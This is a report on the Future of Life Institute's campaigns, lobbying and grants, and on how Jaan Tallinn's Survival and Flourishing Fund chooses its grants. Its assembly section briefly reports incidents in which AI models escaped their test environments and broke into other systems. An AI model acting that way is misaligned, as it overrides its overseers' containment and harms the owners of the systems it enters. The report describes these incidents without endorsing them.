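FLI's leaders have quoted higher figures. Aguirre told the New Orleans meeting that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulation, according to G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*. No result in the February poll reached 95%, and the closest question, on independent safety standards and rigorous oversight, got 72%.

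None of these questions measured how much voters care, and politicians can safely ignore a view that 80% of voters hold if hardly any of them would change their vote over it. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that in July 2026 candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### A million signatures

By September 2026 more than one million people had signed the declaration, over thirty times as many as had signed the 2023 letter. The totals aren't comparable, because a professional petition organisation helped FLI with the declaration.

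FLI and its partners asked Ekō, a campaign group that gathers online signatures against large companies, to help make the declaration "the largest public campaign on AI in history", according to Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). People sign on Ekō's page by giving a name, an email address and a country. Visitors first read that billionaires such as Musk and Sam Altman are treating the world as a laboratory, and must follow a link to read the declaration itself. Many signers probably read Ekō's summary but not the 33 principles.

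Signers can live anywhere, so an American senator can't tell from the total how many are constituents. The form also requires no proof of identity beyond an email address. The total is better evidence of organising capacity, since a campaign can later ask signers to do something else. That capacity may belong largely to Ekō, which keeps the email addresses it collects and uses them for similar campaigns. FLI's own newsletter has about 70,000 subscribers.

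The list of endorsing organisations also needs careful reading, because the number of names overstates how much independent support the document has. The list runs from large unions to a photography business and a travel website, and several names appear twice. It includes FLI itself and the Windfall Trust, whose board includes Aguirre. At least six people from FLI are among the individual endorsers. There is nothing improper in organisers signing their own document, but the large unions and national religious groups are much better evidence of independent support.

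### The Pro-Human Assembly

FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day public event, in Washington on 15 September 2026, eight months after the private meeting in New Orleans. Nearly 300 people filled the ballroom, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), a report from the American public radio network NPR.

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, spoke first, followed by Bannon. They agreed that the AI companies had too much power, but on little else. Sanders said he would introduce a bill with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, to ban superintelligent AI permanently. That is stricter than FLI's own position, which would lift the ban once its conditions were met. He also hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted less contact with China and said American laboratories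 should send all their Chinese staff home.

This is a serious difficulty for the coalition because a durable pause would probably need China to take part, and supporters of Bannon's programme would find it hard to negotiate the treaty Sanders wants. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, also spoke and was mainly concerned with unemployment and the dignity of work, according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026).

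The assembly produced, or at least coincided with, some political movement. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) described new pressure on Washington to act.

FLI can't take credit for much of that pressure. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed slowing down days earlier, after a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and broke into other systems. Warren might well have taken the same position without the assembly. FLI contributed a coalition that was ready when the news broke, with speakers from both parties who would share a stage.

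Trump had dismissed the warnings that week as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would let China win the AI race.

Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy specialist at Georgetown University, supports compulsory safety testing. But he told The National that the recent incidents came from careless product and test design rather than from more capable AI, so vague agreements to slow development might do more harm than good. He is probably right that better containment would have prevented some of the incidents, but a careless test does far more damage when the AI is capable enough to escape on its own.

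### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

FLI's lobbying is small compared with its publicity. Its federal lobbying filings up to March 2026 total about $450,000, according to Congress Wiki, a website that compiles the official disclosures. The law firm Dentons lobbies for FLI. Its lobbyists have included a former staff assistant to two Democratic senators and a former special assistant to a transportation secretary, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*.

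The early filings had little to do with bans. The bills they mention, as listed by ProPublica, include several annual spending bills and the one that became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes computer chips and research. Some of those bills fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes guidance on AI risk, which is probably why FLI took an interest.

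FLI reported nearly as much lobbying, about $400,000, on its tax return for 2024 alone. A charity's tax return counts attempts to influence state legislatures as well as Congress, and appeals to the public to support or oppose a particular bill, while the federal disclosures cover contact with federal officials. The tax return is therefore the better guide to how much FLI lobbies inside the United States.

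FLI can point to a clearer result in Brussels. The EU's AI Act began as a law about particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. FLI argued that it should also cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, which people can use for almost anything, and the final law does. It is harder to judge how much credit FLI deserves, because ChatGPT came out during the negotiations and made the gap obvious.

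FLI's audited accounts don't separate lobbying from other programmes, and its finances page gives no figure for lobbying costs. The page refers readers to FLI's entry in the EU Transparency Register, where lobbying organisations declare their annual costs.

### Working with Florida

In March 2026 Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, directed state agencies to work with FLI on AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. They agreed to produce a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from these chatbots. Tegmark also took part in an AI policy discussion that DeSantis hosted.

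FLI is giving the state practical help here with a harm that people already report, rather than pressing for a bill. FLI doesn't accept government funding, so Florida presumably isn't paying it, but there is no public figure for what FLI spends on the project. The reporting form could eventually produce useful evidence about companion apps. Since anyone can fill in such a form, it would be better for finding cases to investigate than for estimating how common the harm is.

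### Does FLI pay for election advertising?

FLI has a related nonprofit called Future of Life Action and Research. American charities often put "Action" in the name of a 501(c)(4) arm, which can do some electoral work, so this may be one. FLI's audited accounts don't confirm this. They show only that Aguirre sits on the nonprofit's board and that it owed FLI $2,883 for shared payroll and other costs at the end of 2025. The Future of Life Foundation owed over 300 times as much. Future of Life Action and Research therefore made almost no use of FLI's staff in 2025, and was probably either dormant or just starting. Its tax return would show what kind of organisation it is.

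FLI is a charity, so it can't back candidates itself. It also isn't among the big electoral spenders on AI that Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* lists from federal election records. The largest was Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, with $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

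Public First Action is separate from FLI, which refuses Anthropic's money. There is no public evidence that FLI or an affiliate has paid for advertisements for or against a candidate. A news survey of the largest groups could have missed a small purchase, but the Federal Election Commission's database would still list it.

Protect What's Human is harder to classify. All five states where the ads were running in March were due to elect a senator that November, and AFP described the campaign as targeting voters there. An advertiser might choose such states to make AI an election issue or to get senators' attention. Both aims are legal for a charity, provided the ads don't favour a candidate. Ads that never mention a candidate fall outside the federal reporting rules, so millions of dollars could be spent in these states without appearing in Federal Election Commission records. But broadcasters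 have to keep public files on ads about national political issues, and those would show what FLI bought, where and when.

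## Which organisations receive the institute's grants?

FLI's grants go to policy institutes, universities, media projects, unions, churches and its own affiliates. They totalled $9.2 million in 2023, about $7.3 million in 2024 and $26.7 million in 2025. The 2024 tax return names every American organisation that received a grant, but no complete list is public for 2025.

### How much stays in the family?

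In 2022 FLI moved at least $190.6 million to related organisations, and it seems to have done the same on a smaller scale in 2023. Grantable counts only four FLI grants to American organisations that year, worth about $8.9 million in total, judging by its figures. The Lightcone Foundation, a charity that FLI's own directors run, probably received $6.5 million of that, or about 70%.

The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research lab, was one of the outside recipients. FLI recommended $500,000 for the lab's Talk to the City and Moral Mirror projects, according to FLI's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023). Talk to the City is software for finding out what large groups of people think.

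The Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* reports 16 grants for 2023, compared with four in Grantable. Some of the other 12 probably went to foreign recipients. FLI may also have paid some from a donor-advised fund, which it says it sometimes does. FLI records the expense when it puts money into such a fund, so its accounts never show the eventual recipient. FLI and Lightcone together gave the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $20 million in 2021 and 2022, at least half of it for a donor-advised fund, so they could have paid for many grants this way.

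The affiliates received very little in 2024. Wise Ancestors, the conservation project whose board includes Aguirre, got $169,000, or about 2% of the total.

Most of the 2025 money probably also went to organisations unaffiliated with FLI. The note on related organisations in FLI's audited accounts lists the $45.2 million it received from Lightcone but no grants from FLI to affiliates. American accounting rules require charities to disclose large transactions of this kind, so a big grant to an affiliate should appear there.

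### The 2024 recipients

FLI paid out $7,457,618 in grants in 2024, according to Siviq's copy of its tax return.

| Recipient | Paid in 2024 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $2,470,096 | Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and university research on nuclear war |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | $1,500,000 | General support |
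| Federation of American Scientists | $750,000 | How AI affects global risks |
| CAF America | $619,861 | University research on nuclear war |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $365,000 | Work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Foresight Institute | $247,000 | A course on imagining future worlds |
| Wise Ancestors | $169,000 | Conserving biodiversity |
| Longview Philanthropy USA | $100,000 | Solutions to collective action problems |
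| Four smaller American recipients | $65,000 | Advocacy, governance research and a contest prize |
| Foreign organisations | $1,046,661 | Not named |
| Individuals | $125,000 | Not named |

Two of the four largest recipients, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and CAF America, are intermediaries that pass money on to other groups. They and the unnamed foreign organisations received 55% of the total, and the return doesn't show how much of that money any final recipient got.

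The Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2024 lists some of the recipients. FLI approved $250,000 for Encode, a youth advocacy group, and $294,160 for The Elders, a group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. It also approved $150,000 for Tarbell to pay established journalists to report on harms from AI. If FLI paid all three in full through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, nearly $1.8 million was left for the Collective Intelligence Project and nuclear war research. Nuclear war research therefore received between 8% and 32% of FLI's grants that year.

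The unnamed foreign grants are harder to explain. Sub-Saharan Africa received $665,111, almost two-thirds of the foreign total. That April, FLI took part in a conference in Sierra Leone where West African governments agreed to support a treaty on autonomous weapons. The money may have supported related work, but this is a guess.

The grants FLI announced were larger than the sums it paid in 2024. It approved $1.5 million for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI's effects on nuclear deterrence, biology and cyber security over 18 months, and paid half of that in 2024. It approved $1.85 million for IASEAI and paid $1.5 million that year. FLI records a conditional grant only once the recipient has substantially met the conditions, so it probably recorded the rest in 2025.

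Three sources give different totals for FLI's 2024 grants. The annual report gives $8,447,913 for grantmaking, which is the tax return's total of $7,457,618 plus $990,295 that FLI spent on "grant service contracts". The audited figure of $7.3 million seems to leave out the $125,000 that FLI paid to individuals.

### What is known about 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* highlights eight grants to institutions:

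- Unmasking AI, a journalism project on AI companies and their relationship with governments
- CARMA, which does research on the risks of advanced AI and promotes it to policymakers
- Organized Intelligence, a faith-based initiative in Utah
- the Foresight Institute, for a programme on hopeful futures
- HITRECORD, which makes films and online videos
- a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at a research institute on marriage and child well-being
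- IASEAI, for general support again
- the Talos Fellowship, which starts people on AI policy careers in Europe

The sixth recipient is almost certainly the Institute for Family Studies, which endorsed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration in 2026. FLI describes the group's research as respected across the ideological spectrum. The endorsement may well be sincere, but FLI had funded the group to work on the same theme.

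FLI also publishes recommended amounts for individual grants. The largest sums it paid to American recipients in 2025 will be public only when its tax return for that year is, and the latest return in ProPublica's database is for 2024. Foreign recipients will probably stay unnamed even then.

The grants that FLI has announced don't obviously add up to $26.7 million. Its main open call that year had a budget of up to $5 million, and the unpaid parts of the 2024 grants to the Federation of American Scientists and IASEAI come to $1.1 million. To account for the remaining $20.6 million or more, the eight highlighted grants and another 13 on the concentration of power would have to average about $1 million each, far more than FLI usually gives in its open calls. FLI may have made a few very large grants, or put a large sum into a donor-advised fund to spend later.

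### The $25 million research programme

FLI announced its largest grant programme in June 2021, a few weeks after Buterin's gift. The programme was to spend $25 million over several years on reducing existential risk. Tegmark and two of FLI's grants staff, Andrea Berman and Daniel Filan, introduced it on the institute's podcast as a programme on "AI existential safety".

The institute's best-known grants are the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Doctoral fellows receive tuition, a stipend and research money for the length of their studies. The third class, announced in 2024, consisted of doctoral students Luke Bailey and Angira Sharma and postdocs Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Nandi Schoots.

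FLI wants these researchers to have no financial ties to the AI companies. Fellows must confirm that they know FLI's view of leaving the fellowship to work for such a company, "even on a safety team", according to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. This is a drawback for students, since the companies employ many of the people who do this research. FLI runs the fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation, one of its affiliates, so part of the cost may be in that foundation's accounts instead of FLI's.

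The fellowships alone probably could not use up $25 million. If each fellow costs about $100,000 a year, and a doctorate takes five years and a postdoc three, the 2024 class would cost about $1.6 million in all. Other research may count towards the total, such as FLI's $3 million programme on the effects of nuclear war, which launched in 2022 and made ten grants. FLI's accounts don't track spending against the $25 million.

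In 2024 FLI also joined an SFF grant round on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are mechanisms built into AI chips that could check or enforce rules about how people use the chips. FLI and SFF usually make their grants separately.

### Small grants for papers

FLI ran two small research calls in 2024. One was for papers on how AI might affect the United Nations' goals on poverty, health, energy and climate. FLI received more than 100 submissions, most of them from the Global South, and gave ten applicants $15,000 each for papers on subjects such as maternal mortality and labour markets. The other call was for designs for global institutions to govern advanced AI. FLI chose six, including a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, and a Global AGI Agency.

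These calls were cheap, since all 16 papers at $15,000 each would have cost $240,000, about 3% of that year's grants. FLI gained detailed proposals and contacts in countries where it had few, though a short paper can't do much more than sketch an institution as complicated as CERN.

### Power concentration and public engagement

FLI's next call, which closed in October 2024, led to 13 grants for work on preventing AI from concentrating power in a few hands. This risk also worries people who doubt that AI will ever escape control, because a company or government that controls a very capable system could be dangerous.

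The largest of the recent open calls had a budget of up to $5 million for groups that would educate and organise the public, or particular communities, on AI. FLI offered $100,000 to $500,000 per project and said it strongly preferred applications that included professional organisers. Large protests were eligible. FLI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* describes 14 funded projects, so the average grant was at most about $357,000 if FLI kept to its budget.

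Several of the institute's grants involve organised labour. One funds a project that brings unions together on Talk to the City, the AI Objectives Institute's software. Another funds work to mobilise unions in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI. Other projects train students and workers in industries that AI is disrupting, organise parents, and hold a summit for people in creative jobs. A few grants are for groups that campaign against superintelligence.

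The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and AI and Faith, a religious network, are writing educational material for religious communities. FLI recommended $242,981 for the think tank in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Institute for Security and Technology*, 2025). The money is probably for that project, since the date and amount fit this grant call.

### Religious groups

FLI then launched a call only for religious projects, offering up to $1.5 million in total through grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Applications closed in February 2026. FLI funded 16 projects, which cover most of the big Christian denominations as well as Islam, Hinduism and Judaism. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* describes each one.

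The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, will discuss AI in its podcast and its training for church leaders. New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, will hold an event in Washington. A project at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will write a course for pastors on the dangers of AI companions. Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration of principles, and a group in India will do something similar from a Hindu perspective. Organized Intelligence, the Utah initiative that FLI funded in 2025, won a second grant.

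If FLI stayed within its budget, the average grant was under $94,000. FLI had expected most requests to be for $100,000 to $150,000, so it seems to have given smaller grants to more groups.

FLI required every applicant to identify "red lines", uses of AI that their religion should never accept. Applicants could choose their own, but FLI gave examples, including a letter by evangelical leaders against "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". It also warned of a "secular elite" that wants to build an "AI god". People who thought superintelligence might be a blessing would have had little reason to apply. The declarations from these projects will show that respected religious figures hold these views, but not how common the views are among believers.

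### Film-makers and online creators

FLI supports online content about AI through its Digital Media Accelerator, listed in the institute's *Our work*. It also pays for creative work through contests. Its 2024 Superintelligence Imagined contest offered $70,000 in prizes and drew more than 180 entries. Suzy Shepherd won the $20,000 grand prize for *Writing Doom*, a short film set in a television writers' room.

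FLI's spending on creators is hard to tell from its accounts because the money could be in any of several lines. One is "contracts and awards", which is separate from grants and grew from $657,760 in 2023 to $2.0 million in 2025. HITRECORD's grant presumably falls under grants, and FLI may count some paid videos as marketing.

### From research to public engagement

FLI spent all the money from its first call on research. The 37 winners came from almost 300 proposals and worked on computer science, law, economics and policy, as Tegmark announced in *And the winners are…* (2015). A second research call in 2018 led to ten grants.

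By 2024, technical research on AI safety received a small share of the grant money. The only payment clearly for this research was $365,000, or 5% of the total, for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Even if every unnamed foreign organisation and individual did technical research, the share would be only 21%. Policy work received much more, with IASEAI and the Federation of American Scientists alone getting 30%.

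FLI also pays for research through contracts. In 2024 it paid Mithril Security, a French company, $1.45 million for research on making computing hardware secure, about four times what it gave for the Berkeley work.

FLI moved to public engagement after 2024. Its 2025 highlights and its calls on power concentration, public engagement and religion total 51 grants, of which 30 (59%) came from the engagement and religious calls. Those two calls' share of the money is smaller, because the engagement call's budget was at most 19% of what FLI granted in 2025, and the religious grants came a year later. Some of the highlighted grants, such as HITRECORD's, are also for public engagement, so its true share of the 2025 money could be well above 19%.

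In the engagement call, FLI argued that many lawmakers understand the dangers of AI but feel no pressure to act because they don't believe voters are worried. Organised groups, it said, could make existing concern visible. This is a sensible reason to pay professional organisers instead of more researchers, if voters are as concerned as FLI thinks. FLI still funds research, and its technical fellowships took applications again in late 2025.

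### How FLI checks applicants

FLI doesn't accept unsolicited funding requests. Outsiders can apply to its open calls, contests and fellowships, and FLI also funds partners who work closely with its staff on FLI projects.

Applicants to the engagement call first sent three statements of up to 200 words each, on the project, its expected impact and their track record. FLI invited some of them to write a full proposal of up to eight pages with a detailed budget, and outside experts reviewed these proposals confidentially. FLI said it was unlikely to fund overly partisan projects or ones that dismissed the risks of advanced AI. It capped overheads at 15%. For projects lasting several years, it planned to fund the first year and continue only if the work went well.

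Before paying a foreign organisation, FLI seeks an "equivalency determination", a finding that the organisation would qualify as a public charity under American law. For its religious grant call, FLI said it would also check for sanctions. These checks establish whether a payment is legal and aren't designed to find out what the recipient believes.

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo, which investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI had learned about the newspaper's positions only a few months later, while checking the applicant before payment, and had immediately revoked the offer.

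FLI published its own response on 18 January under the title "Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal". The title omits that FLI had offered the money before it rejected the proposal. According to Tegmark, the checks stopped the payment, and Expo reported an offer, not a transfer. FLI's tax return can't show whether the money was paid, because it doesn't name foreign recipients.

FLI's mistake was to make the offer before finding out what sort of newspaper Nya Dagbladet was. It publishes openly, and Tegmark is Swedish, so someone at FLI could have read it. Outside review might have caught the problem earlier, but FLI has described such review only for its open calls, and it also makes individual grants outside them.

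FLI now states that it won't fund anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment. An extremist newspaper that avoided all three could still meet that condition, so FLI depends on its staff to check an applicant's views before promising money.

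## How does Jaan Tallinn decide where his money goes?

Tallinn leaves most of the choosing to a changing panel of outsiders, who rate applications, and software turns their ratings into a list of grants. But he keeps a good deal of control, because he helps choose the panel, decides how much weight each member gets, and can alter the amounts at the end. At FLI, by contrast, staff design grant programmes and pick the winners, much as an ordinary foundation would.

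### A fund with little money of its own

SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had donated to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research on existential risk. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped invent its way of choosing grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is closer to a website with a set of procedures than to a foundation. It calls itself a "virtual fund" that helps donors decide where to give, and it tells applicants that it "is not a grantmaking entity". It does keep a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that FLI has also used. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), writes the software and runs operations.

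An "SFF grant" is therefore a recommendation that Tallinn then funds. SFF warns that a few recommendations may never become grants because he finds them too difficult or slow to arrange.

Tallinn hasn't always been the only donor. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, took part in an early round, according to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*. Tallinn was the sole funder in 2025, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him in 2026.

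The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grant rounds grew from $2.0 million at the end of 2019 to $5.4 million in 2020 and $42.3 million in 2023, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF publishes an estimate before each round, and every round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded the top of that estimate, so the estimates are best read as cautious minimums.

### Tallinn's pledge and the price of ether

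In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to making grants each year from 2020 to 2024 worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether. He counted only "endpoint grants", meaning money for groups that do the work themselves. He noted that his reported total for 2021 included $1.9 million for organisations that pass money on, some of which probably shouldn't count.

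He reported the results in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022), *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (2023), *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025). The last column below adds up the totals SFF reported for its rounds.

| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum under the pledge | Grants Tallinn reported | SFF rounds |
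|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718 | $14.4 million | $22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $994 | $19.9 million | $23 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $1,190 | $23.8 million | $44 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42.0 million | $51 million | $24.0 million |

The last two columns measure slightly different things. SFF's rounds can include other donors' money, and Tallinn may pay a grant the year after SFF recommends it. The 2023 rounds also include $9.62 million organised by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme.

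Tallinn gave about $140 million over the four years, 40% more than he had promised. The pledge was safe for someone rich in ether, because on any day of the year he could cover what he owed by selling at most 20,000 ether. He was rich in ether when he made the pledge. Coinspeaker's *Skype Co-founder Donates Bitcoin and Ethereum to UK AI Firm* (2020), relaying a Fortune article, reported that he held most of his wealth in Bitcoin and Ethereum.

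Tallinn's giving seems to have followed the price over the whole period, since the lowest price nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024 and his grants more than doubled. The two match poorly from year to year. The lowest price rose by 20% in 2023 and his grants by 91%, while in 2024 the price rose by 76% and his grants by only 16%.

The years since the pledge ended are a better test of whether Tallinn's giving follows the price of ether, because the price has both risen and fallen. Ether reached nearly $5,000 in August 2025 and dropped sharply in early 2026, according to Fortune's *Price of Ethereum* (2026). SFF still recommended giving about $34.1 million of his money in its main 2026 round, compared with $34.9 million in 2025. The price of ether probably influenced the scale of his giving, which grew several times over after the 2021 boom, but it doesn't seem to determine how much he gives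 each year. His stake in Anthropic may now matter as much as his cryptocurrency, though outsiders can't easily estimate its value.

Tallinn told readers of his 2024 overview that he would keep giving, but he did not announce a new formula. When one reader asked whether he had a plan for spending his fortune, given how soon he thinks powerful AI may arrive, he replied that he did not. He wrote that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious what to spend it on.

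### How the S-process works

The "S" stands for simulation. The S-process is based on marginal utility, or how much good the next dollar would do, whereas most grant committees ask whether an applicant deserves money. Marginal utility depends on how much money the applicant already has. A small group's first $100,000 may let it pay its founder a salary, while its tenth $100,000 may achieve very little.

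In outline, a round goes like this:

1. Each recommender rates every serious applicant. The software has offered three settings for this: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money is useless, and how quickly the value falls in between.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants over several meetings and revise their ratings.
3. The funder rates the recommenders in the same way, by stating how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar.
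4. The software simulates the spending. It passes each dollar to the recommender whom the funder currently values most, and that person's ratings determine which applicant gets it.
5. The funder looks at the results and makes final adjustments.

In an invented example, two recommenders, Anna and Ben, have $300,000 to distribute. A research lab, a training course and a campaign group each ask for $150,000. Anna and Ben rate each $50,000 an applicant could receive from 0 (worthless) to 10 (excellent).

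| Applicant | Anna: first, second and third $50,000 | Ben: first, second and third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 8, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Training course | 7, 6, 3 | 5, 4, 2 |
| Campaign group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 7 |

Suppose the funder trusts them equally, so they take turns giving out $50,000. Anna gives her first two grants to the lab, the second of which she rates at 8, and Ben gives his first two to the campaign group. Anna then gives $50,000 to the course, because she rates its first $50,000 at 7 and the lab's third at 6. Ben still rates the campaign group above everything else and gives it the last $50,000.

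The campaign group receives $150,000, the lab $100,000 and the course $50,000. The largest grant goes to a group that one of the two recommenders thinks is worthless. If the software had averaged their ratings and funded the best six portions, the lab would have received $150,000, the course $100,000 and the campaign group $50,000.

Ben quite likes the lab too, but he never has to fund it because Anna does. This is one of the method's advantages, since recommenders can put their money where others won't. But it also gives them a reason to rate a popular applicant lower than they think it deserves and leave a colleague to fund it, which is hard to detect because ratings are a matter of judgment.

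The funder's setting is the most powerful. If he valued Ben's judgment for only the first $50,000, the campaign group would get $50,000. He could also leave the ratings unchanged and cut its grant by hand.

### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Six were on the Main Track. Three were on the Fairness Track, which concerns using AI to help people with little power, and three were on the Freedom Track, which concerns the danger that AI will concentrate authority. All twelve could rate any eligible application.

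SFF had estimated the round would distribute $10 million to $20 million, but it recommended $34.33 million. The Freedom Track accounts for much of the excess. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that 86% of the recommended money was for AI.

| Recommended by | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
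| Fairness Track (three people) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | $3.58 million |

The average Freedom Track recommender directed $4.7 million, nearly twice the Main Track average and almost eight times the Fairness Track average. Tallinn must have strongly influenced this, because each recommender's share depends largely on how much he values deferring to that person. SFF doesn't publish his ratings of the recommenders, so any explanation of his preference is a guess.

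The Freedom Track's name is a poor guide to where its money went. From the whole round, applications that asked for the Freedom Track alone received $1.11 million, those that asked for both special tracks received $10.71 million, and those that asked for neither received $18.91 million, more than half the total. The Freedom Track had become a second general panel, and SFF says the distinctions between the tracks became less meaningful.

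The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated thirteenth member of the group whose ratings are the average of everyone else's. It moves a little money towards applicants the whole group likes. FAR AI, a research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way.

MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, is at the other extreme. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for it, with $1,561,000 coming from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. The Fairness Track and the synthetic recommender contributed nothing. A committee that averaged its members' views would probably have given MIRI very little.

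MIRI's case is unusual only in its size. Of the 88 recommendations SFF listed, 30 had the support of only one track, and 17 of those came from the Freedom Track.

Recommenders who strongly object to a grant can publicly disown it, but this doesn't stop the grant. SFF marks such grants as "controversial". Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got $667,000 even though at least two recommenders disowned the recommendation.

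Because the ratings cover every level of funding, SFF can also calculate how the panel would distribute more money. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives simulated results for another $5 million and another $15 million. MIRI would have received only $30,000 of the next $5 million, which suggests that even its admirers thought the main grant had covered most of what it could use well. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would have received $780,000. These results are perhaps the method's most useful by-product, because other donors couldn't learn them from an ordinary list of grants.

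### Speculation Grants

An S-process round takes six to eight months, which is a long time for a small group that needs to pay salaries, so SFF also offers Speculation Grants. People it calls Speculators each have a budget and can approve an application at any time of year. Most groups then receive the money within a month.

Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators. An early one was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit. The programme later grew to about 20 people with a combined budget of roughly $10 million, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*.

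Speculation Grants are somewhat like financial speculation, because a Speculator who spots good groups early can gain a larger budget. SFF adjusts each Speculator's budget after a later round, using what it calls "impact futures". It also deducts the early money from the final recommendation. If a round recommends $200,000 for a group that already has a $50,000 Speculation Grant, the group gets another $150,000.

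If a group's Speculation Grant is larger than its final recommendation, the group can keep the difference. This happened to seven groups in 2025 and cost $0.59 million in total, which is small compared with the roughly $7 million in Speculation Grants that the recommenders endorsed. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for instance, received a Speculation Grant of $235,000 but a final recommendation of $85,000.

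Speculators also largely determine which applications get evaluated, because an applicant normally needs one of their grants before recommenders have to consider it. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guidance for 2026, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. That figure doesn't show how many applicants get through, because it leaves out those who were never evaluated. The share of applicants whom every Speculator turns down could be large, and these decisions come before any discussion by the recommenders. A recommender can still get an application evaluated by "whitelisting" it, but SFF says this is rare.

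### Matching Pledges

SFF introduced Matching Pledges in 2025. Tallinn commits a sum to a group, and the group can collect it only by raising money from other donors before a deadline. Tallinn called the pledges an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

Applicants choose their own matching rate. At 1x, Tallinn adds a dollar for each outside dollar, and at 0.25x he adds 25 cents. A group that accepted a matching pledge got a boost in the S-process because the software also counted the value of the outside money.

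MIRI's $1.607 million recommendation is a maximum. It consists of $215,000 that SFF had already awarded as a Speculation Grant and a $1,392,000 pledge at 1x, which MIRI accepted. To collect the full pledge, MIRI had to raise another $1,392,000 by 31 December 2025. The total Tallinn gave MIRI in 2025 therefore depends on how much it raised.

Other groups had far harder terms. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had a pledge of $696,000 at 0.25x and needed $2.8 million from others to collect all of it. The 29 groups on SFF's list of pledges together needed about $15.4 million from others to claim $8.8 million.

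Matching encourages groups to find other supporters, which should leave them less exposed if Tallinn stops giving. The boost is harder to justify. It makes sense if the match brings in money that wouldn't otherwise have gone to good causes, but a regular donor to MIRI might have given in December anyway, and another might move a gift from one AI safety group to another. In both cases the software would overrate the group's application, and could do so most for groups that already had loyal donors.

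### The Initiative Committee

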